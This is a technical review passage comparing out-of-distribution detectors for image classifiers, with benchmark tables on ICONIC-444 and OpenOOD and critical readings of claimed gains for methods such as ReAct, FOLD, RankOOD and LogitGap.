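Krumpl and colleagues ran 22 post-hoc detectors on a ResNet-18 and a small transformer, with three training runs each, and tuned the detectors' settings on separate outliers. They report FPR95 and FPR99, the shares of outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% and 99% of ID images. They include FPR99 because a food producer would rarely throw away 5% of good products. The table shows both measures in %, averaged over the tasks and networks.

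| Detector | Near, FPR95 | Far, FPR95 | All four groups, FPR95 | All four groups, FPR99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram matrix | 35.7 | 19.8 | 14.0 | 23.5 |
| ViM | 45.4 | 32.4 | 26.9 | 44.7 |
| KNN | 43.8 | 33.6 | 29.1 | 49.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 48.2 | 36.9 | 32.3 | 48.7 |
| ReAct | 60.5 | 47.7 | 51.7 | 70.5 |
| ASH | 62.5 | 49.6 | 56.2 | 76.7 |
| MSP | 68.8 | 60.7 | 62.3 | 81.5 |

The order is nearly the reverse of OpenOOD's on ImageNet-1K, where ASH ranked first, KNN 15th and the Gram matrix detector 16th. By FPR99 on ICONIC-444, ASH ranks 17th. Temperature scaling, which had the best average rank over three OpenOOD benchmarks, ranks 19th, and MSP ranks 20th. MSP ranks 12th by AUROC, so it is weak mainly at strict thresholds.

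Krumpl and colleagues attribute the reversal to the features. On ICONIC-444, the distance between classes is 3.67 times the spread within them, compared with 1.31 on ImageNet, and compact classes suit detectors that model the features. Outliers also produced much the same activations as ID images, so ReAct has little to cut off. The data are not the only difference, however, because the comparison uses both a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, and the Gram matrix code is a modified version of OpenOOD's. The number of classes also matters, as activation-shaping methods such as ReAct and ASH began to overtake ViM, KNN and the Mahalanobis detector on the task with 324 foods.

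Even the leading detector makes errors that would matter in a factory. On the almond task, the Gram matrix detector accepted 90.6% of the wood pellets and 57.6% of the cigarette butts.

The almond task also directly tests the effect of pretraining. The researchers trained a small ConvNeXt from scratch on the almond images and fine-tuned a copy pretrained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives FPR95 (%) without pretraining and then with it.

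| Detector | Near | Far | Extreme (photographs) | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 83.5 → 59.5 | 84.1 → 56.4 | 87.9 → 46.0 | 85.1 → 35.6 |
| KNN | 61.8 → 47.1 | 60.8 → 45.2 | 34.1 → 19.5 | 42.1 → 25.2 |
| ViM | 84.1 → 30.7 | 86.7 → 31.1 | 7.2 → 0.2 | 27.1 → 7.9 |
| Gram matrix | 35.0 → 36.7 | 22.4 → 40.2 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.8 |

The photographs include ImageNet test images, and Krumpl and colleagues suggest that familiarity explains part of the gain on them. But familiarity cannot explain most of the gains in the table. MSP gained 49 points on synthetic images, more than the 42 it gained on photographs, and ViM gained 53 points on near outliers from the sorting machine. ImageNet contains neither kind of image. A simpler explanation is that the almond task has only about 9,400 training images, too few to learn good features from scratch. Pretraining also changed the ranking of the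 six detectors tested. Averaged over the four groups, ViM rose from fourth to first, displacing the Gram matrix detector.

Zero-shot CLIP classified 20.3% of the almond images correctly with standard prompts and 34.7% after the researchers tuned the prompts, compared with 95.5% for the ResNet-18. MCM's AUROC was 43.7% on near outliers, 22.9% on photographs and 9.6% on synthetic images, so CLIP matched a black square or a patch of noise to an almond class more sharply than it matched most almonds. This fits the account of sharpness, since seven names for almond products are likely to be about equally similar to any almond. GL-MCM, the other zero-shot score tested, also uses a softmax and did no better. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the maximum logit would work on almonds, as it does on birds.

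## How much has been gained over the 2017 baseline

Detector rankings change with the network, the outliers and the ID classes, but a detector's lead over MSP on the same images and network still gives a rough measure of progress since 2017. OpenOOD's results allow this comparison for 19 other post-hoc scores.

### What a better score adds

The table compares the AUROC (%) of MSP with that of the best other post-hoc score in Zhang and colleagues' results. The last column shows how much the better score reduces the number of misordered ID-OOD pairs.

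| ID set | Outliers | MSP | Best other score | Gain | Fewer misordered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 88.03 | 90.64 (KNN) | 2.61 | 22% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.27 | 81.05 (maximum logit) | 0.78 | 4% |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 83.34 | 83.69 (temperature scaling) | 0.35 | 2% |
| ImageNet-1K | near | 76.02 | 78.17 (ASH) | 2.15 | 9% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 90.73 | 93.48 (ViM) | 2.75 | 30% |
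| CIFAR-100 | far | 77.76 | 82.92 (relative Mahalanobis) | 5.16 | 23% |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 90.13 | 93.90 (ASH) | 3.77 | 38% |
| ImageNet-1K | far | 85.23 | 95.74 (ASH) | 10.51 | 71% |

The average gain is 1.5 points on near-OOD and 5.5 points on far-OOD. Most of the progress has therefore been on outliers that were already fairly easy to detect.

Training noise does not explain the gains on the three smaller benchmarks. Even the smallest gain, 0.35 points on ImageNet-200, is more than five times the standard deviation of either score over three runs (0.06 for MSP and 0.04 for temperature scaling). That gain has little practical use, however, because both scores have an FPR95 of 54.82% on these outliers, with OOD as the positive class. ImageNet-1K has only one network, so there is no spread over runs to compare with its gain of 2.15 points.

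The table also overstates the gains from newer scores, because the winner of each row was chosen after seeing the test results. The eight rows have six different winners. Among single scores used for all four ID sets, temperature scaling is best on near-OOD, with an average gain of 0.5 points. ViM is best on far-OOD, with an average gain of 3.8 points, but it is 3.3 points worse than MSP on near-OOD.

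Temperature scaling, which dates from 2017, is the only one of the 19 scores that beats MSP on near-OOD for all four ID sets. On ImageNet-200, it is the only one that beats MSP. On ImageNet-1K, ASH (2023) beats temperature scaling by one point.

Zhang and colleagues found that near-OOD and far-OOD scores on ImageNet-1K tend to rise together, with near-OOD scores rising more slowly. They suggest that researchers mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD sets. Contamination of SSB-hard also hides some of the near-OOD progress, but the best gain over MSP on ImageNet-OOD was similarly small, at 0.9 points.

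### What changing the training adds

Two training methods stand out on CIFAR-10. LogitNorm rescales logit vectors to a fixed length during training, so the network can't lower its loss on easy images by enlarging all its logits, which would make it overconfident. RotPred also trains the network to predict how far an image has been rotated, and its score combines the class and rotation predictions.

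The table compares near-OOD AUROC (in %) for the sources of improvement. VOS, another training method, creates artificial outliers in the network's feature space, while outlier exposure uses real ones.

| ID set | MSP | Best post-hoc score | Best training method without real outliers | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 | 90.64 | 92.68 (RotPred) | 94.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 | 81.05 | 80.93 (VOS) | 88.30 |
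| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 | 83.69 | 82.66 (LogitNorm) | 84.84 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.02 | 78.17 | 76.52 (RotPred) | not tested |

On CIFAR-10, RotPred beats MSP by 4.7 points and LogitNorm beats it by 4.3, with standard deviations below 0.3. On the other three ID sets, no training method without real outliers beats the best post-hoc score. LogitNorm does 0.7 to 1.8 points worse than MSP on near-OOD for all three. On far-OOD, however, it beats MSP by 2.9 to 6.3 points for all four ID sets. KNN is the only post-hoc score that is nearly as consistent, with far-OOD gains of 2.2 to 5.0 points.

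Zhang and colleagues suggest that training methods need larger networks or longer training on ImageNet. Their ImageNet-1K comparison doesn't rule this out, because several of the networks were fine-tuned for only 30 epochs. Some training methods, including RotPred, can also take orders of magnitude longer per image than MSP at test time.

Data augmentation can add to the gain from a better score, as ASH's 82.2% with AugMix on ImageNet-1K's near-OOD sets showed.

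### Real outliers in training

Outlier exposure gives the largest near-OOD gains in OpenOOD, at 6.8 points over MSP on CIFAR-10 and 8.0 on CIFAR-100. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) defines the method by adding a second term to the usual training loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}}(f(x'))\big] .$$

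For a classifier, the second term pushes an outlier's softmax probabilities towards the same value for every class. A 100-class network that learned this perfectly would give every outlier an MSP of 0.01. The 2018 paper kept the training and test outliers disjoint and reported that the network's detection ability carried over to new kinds of outliers.

The gain from outlier exposure varies with the test set. On far-OOD, it is 5.3 points for CIFAR-10 and 3.7 for CIFAR-100, where the standard deviation is 1.5. For ImageNet-200, outlier exposure gains 1.5 points on near-OOD but loses 1.1 on far-OOD.

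The near-OOD average on CIFAR-100 is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' explanation that the training outliers resemble Tiny ImageNet, but does not prove it. An average of 88.3% could come from 100% on Tiny ImageNet and 76.6% on CIFAR-10, which is below MSP's average, or from about 88% on both.

For CIFAR-10, the same arithmetic suggests a broader gain. Even if the network separated Tiny ImageNet perfectly, its AUROC on CIFAR-100 would have to be at least 89.6%, above MSP's average of 88.0% for the two sets. Tiny ImageNet's resemblance to TIN-597 therefore probably doesn't account for the whole improvement.

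Drawing training and test outliers from a common source does not guarantee a large gain either. The training outliers for ImageNet-200 are the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K, and SSB-hard comes from the same parent collection, yet the gain on SSB-hard is only 1.5 points.

Three other methods in OpenOOD train on the same outliers but gain much less, so the benefit depends on the training method. On CIFAR-100's near-OOD sets, MSP reaches 80.3% without any outliers. MixOE, which blends ID images with outliers, reaches 81.0%. UDG, which sorts the outliers by clustering, reaches 78.0%, and MCD, which trains several classification layers to give different predictions on outliers, reaches 77.1%. On ImageNet-200, UDG also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 86.4% to 68.1%.

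### Stronger backbones

Changing the network can affect detection performance as much as changing the score. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several scores on four other convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives AUROC (%) averaged over OpenOOD's five ImageNet outlier sets. The ResNet-50 figures come from OpenOOD.

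| Network | MSP | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.55 | 83.39 |
| DenseNet | 79.80 | 82.08 |
| ResNeXt | 82.00 | 84.09 |
| Wide ResNet | 83.19 | 84.86 |
| RegNet | 88.05 | 90.79 |

MSP on the RegNet beats every post-hoc scoring method that OpenOOD tested on the ResNet-50 except ASH, which reaches 88.71%. Temperature scaling on the RegNet beats ASH as well. Switching networks can therefore add more than six points without changing the scoring method. The comparison does not show why the RegNet is better, since the networks may differ in size, accuracy and training recipe.

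Gains from stronger networks may not carry over to new outliers. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) draws its outliers from the ImageNet-1K validation set, which removes most differences in how the images were collected. EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, had a mean FPR95 of 21.2% on other outlier sets and 65.0% on this one, even with the best detector chosen for each set. No combination of network and detector got below 64.4% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, in tests covering 21 post-hoc detectors.

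The new set was also the hardest for each of the eight supervised networks, by 7.1 points for a ResNet-50 and 18.2 points for a SwinV2. A Mahalanobis-type score was best or within 2.3 points of the best on every network. Scores that reshape activations or weights, such as ReAct and ASH, did worst as a group, although they had the largest gains on OpenOOD's ResNet-50.

### Claimed and re-measured gains

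The original papers reported much larger gains than OpenOOD did. The table compares the two for three methods, in AUROC points gained or lost relative to MSP. ODIN's claimed gain is an average over five photographic outlier sets on a DenseNet, and the Mahalanobis detector's is for SVHN on a ResNet-34. ReAct's claimed gains are averages over six outlier sets on CIFAR and four on ImageNet-1K.

| Detector | ID set | Claimed gain | OpenOOD, near | OpenOOD, far |
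|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | CIFAR-10 | +3.9 | −5.2 | −2.8 |
| ODIN | CIFAR-100 | +17.7 | −0.4 | +1.5 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | CIFAR-10 | +9.3 | −27.6 | −16.8 |
| ReAct | CIFAR-10 | +3.1 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| ReAct | CIFAR-100 | +10.7 | +0.5 | +2.6 |
| ReAct | ImageNet-1K | +11.0 | +1.4 | +8.4 |

Liang and colleagues tested ODIN on the speckled images from 2017 and chose its settings separately for each outlier set. OpenOOD removes both advantages, and ODIN's gain over the baseline on CIFAR-100 almost disappears. The networks also differ, so the table can't show how much of the loss comes from removing each advantage.

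**Mahalanobis.** *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* reports a gain from 89.9% to 99.1%, using input noise and layer weights fitted to examples of the test outliers. Without these two additions the score was 93.9%, so they account for more than half of the gain. In OpenOOD, the plain single-layer version scores 3.8 points below MSP on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets and 1.0 point below on the far-OOD sets, and the version with all layers does far worse.

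ReAct's ImageNet claim holds up best. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) reported an FPR95 of 31.4% on a ResNet-50, compared with 56.5% for ODIN, the best earlier method in its comparison. The method caps activations at their 90th percentile on ID images, a threshold chosen by comparing seven percentiles on images of random noise, without using the test outliers. OpenOOD confirms about three quarters of the AUROC gain on far-OOD sets, two of which (iNaturalist and Textures) also occur in the original test.

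Part of the original gain is still suspect. In Places, 59.5% of the images show a training class, so a perfect detector would have an FPR95 of 56.5%. ReAct's was 33.9%, which means it accepted at most 57% of those images, and rejecting the rest improved its score.

The gain also depended on the network from the start. ReAct's FPR95 was 9.2 points below ODIN's on MobileNet, a small network for mobile devices, and 25.1 points below it on the ResNet-50.

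The gains claimed on CIFAR shrink mainly because OpenOOD uses different outliers. Sun and colleagues and OpenOOD both trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs and tested on SVHN, Textures and Places365. Sun and colleagues also tested on cropped LSUN, resized LSUN and iSUN, all from the 2017 protocol, while OpenOOD's far-OOD group has MNIST instead. Differences in tuning or training details may also contribute. Much of the original lead over MSP came from the energy score rather than ReAct's cap. On CIFAR-100, the energy score alone was six points ahead of MSP, and the cap added 4.7.

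OpenOOD's re-measurements are not fully independent of the original papers. Yiyou Sun and Yixuan Li, two of ReAct's three authors, also co-wrote the version 1.5 paper, and Li co-wrote the ODIN paper. Their involvement makes it less likely that the low scores come from misunderstanding the methods.

### Detectors from late 2025 and 2026

FOLD, the detector that Park and colleagues proposed in June 2026, starts from the observation that a network's loss surface curves more sharply at outliers than at ID images. Measuring this curvature over all the weights is slow, so FOLD measures the curvature of the energy function with respect to the features. If $p_c$ is the softmax probability of class $c$ and $w_c$ is that class's weight vector in the last layer, the score works out as

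$$S_{\text{FOLD}} = \sum_c p_c \lVert w_c \rVert^2 - \Big\lVert \sum_c p_c w_c \Big\rVert^2 .$$

The FOLD score is the spread of the class weight vectors, weighted by probability, and a high value indicates an outlier. The score is zero if one class has all the probability and $\tfrac14\lVert w_1 - w_2\rVert^2$ if two classes share it equally. FOLD therefore measures softmax uncertainty, as MSP does, but it also depends on how different the competing classes are.

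Before computing the score, FOLD divides the features by $\lVert h\rVert^{\alpha}$, a partial version of the normalisation in *Mahalanobis++*. The best $\alpha$ is near 1 on CIFAR-10 and near 0.2 on ImageNet. AutoFOLD chooses $\alpha$ without real outliers. It removes the correct class's logit for each ID validation image, treats the results as artificial outliers and picks the $\alpha$ that best separates them from ID data.

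The table gives AUROC (%) for each ID set, averaged over all of OpenOOD's outlier sets. The earlier scores are copied from OpenOOD's published results.

| ID set | MSP | Best earlier score | FOLD | FOLD with ReAct | AutoFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.83 | 92.19 (KNN) | 92.46 | 92.30 | 92.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.60 | 82.00 (relative Mahalanobis) | 81.94 | 82.22 | 79.76 |
| ImageNet-200 | 87.41 | 89.29 (ASH) | 88.65 | 89.07 | 88.37 |
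| ImageNet-1K | 81.55 | 88.71 (ASH) | 85.74 | 88.04 | 84.38 |
| Mean | 84.35 | 86.28 (ReAct) | 87.20 | 87.91 | 86.24 |

FOLD gains 2.9 points over MSP on average and does well on all four ID sets, whereas earlier scores tended to fail on at least one. It beats the previous best only on CIFAR-10, by 0.3 points. The 1.63-point improvement in the abstract is for FOLD combined with ReAct. With automatic tuning, that combination falls from 87.91% to 86.15%, slightly below ReAct alone. The comparison is a little unfair to the automatic version, because OpenOOD tuned the earlier scores on validation outliers.

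The average also gives more weight to far-OOD detection. It counts every outlier set equally, so far-OOD sets make up two thirds of each CIFAR score and three fifths of each ImageNet score.

Much of FOLD's gain comes from the normalisation, not the curvature. Without normalisation, FOLD scores 89.7% on CIFAR-10, about the same as MSP. Normalisation raises MSP to 92.0%, within half a point of normalised FOLD. On ImageNet-200, normalised MSP reaches 88.3% and FOLD 88.7%. Park and colleagues include these results as evidence that normalisation helps other scores, but the averages they report for this comparison are unreliable. For full normalisation on ImageNet-200, they report a mean AUROC of 79.0%, but the seven scores in that row average 66.7%.

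*RankOOD*, from November 2025, changes the training instead. A trained classifier tends to rank the other classes in a typical order for each predicted class, so a dog photograph might give "cat" the second-highest logit and "truck" the lowest. RankOOD trains a network to keep to that order, using a formula for the probability of a whole ranking $\pi$ of the logits $o$:

$$P(\pi \mid o) = \prod_{i} \frac{e^{o_{\pi_i}}}{\sum_{j \ge i} e^{o_{\pi_j}}} .$$

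Suppose the expected order is dog, cat, truck. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give this order a probability of 0.62, while logits of 3, 0 and 1 give it 0.23. MSP is 0.84 in both cases, so it does not reflect the wrong runner-up in the second image. The final score penalises departures from the expected order, with weights fitted on OpenOOD's validation images.

RankOOD beats MSP on near-OOD by 2.2 points for CIFAR-10, 0.4 for CIFAR-100 and 2.0 for ImageNet-200. The ImageNet-200 gain is the most interesting because it puts RankOOD at 85.3%, above outlier exposure's 84.8%. On each CIFAR dataset, at least one post-hoc score matches or beats RankOOD without retraining. The paper has no results for ImageNet-1K.

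RankOOD reports a 4.3% reduction in FPR95 on ImageNet-200, but this is a relative figure. The rate fell from 52.3% to 50.1%, or about two points. Two features of the setup weaken this result. RankOOD's networks trained for 300 epochs on ImageNet-200 and 500 on CIFAR, while the baselines copied from OpenOOD trained for 100. Longer training can help or hurt detection, so a fair test would run MSP on an ordinary network trained for as long. The paper also calls ImageNet-200 "TinyImageNet", which is a different dataset in OpenOOD. If RankOOD's network was trained on that dataset, its scores would not be comparable with the copied ones.

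A third recent score, LogitGap, comes from Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. It is the average difference between the largest logit and the others:

$$S_{\text{LogitGap}} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=2}^{K}(o_{(1)} - o_{(j)}) = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(\max_c o_c - \bar o\right) .$$

In this basic form, LogitGap ranks images exactly as the "sharpness" measure for zero-shot detectors does, and on CLIP that measure performs almost identically to MCM. The refined version averages only over the top $N$ logits, which can change the ranking. The paper proves that LogitGap is at least as good as MCM if MCM's temperature exceeds $2(K-1)$, or 1,998 for ImageNet-1K. MCM normally uses a temperature of 1, and at very high temperatures the two scores rank images almost identically, so the proof gives little evidence of a gain in practice.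 The main tests use NINCO, ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-O, and their results cannot be included in the OpenOOD comparison above.

The results for FOLD, RankOOD and LogitGap come from the groups that developed them, and no independent reproduction is known. *One Model, Many Behaviors* re-ran 21 older scores on 56 networks, but it appeared five months before FOLD and excludes methods that need their own training, such as RankOOD. Park and colleagues have published FOLD's code, so anyone with OpenOOD's networks could check its scores without training anything.
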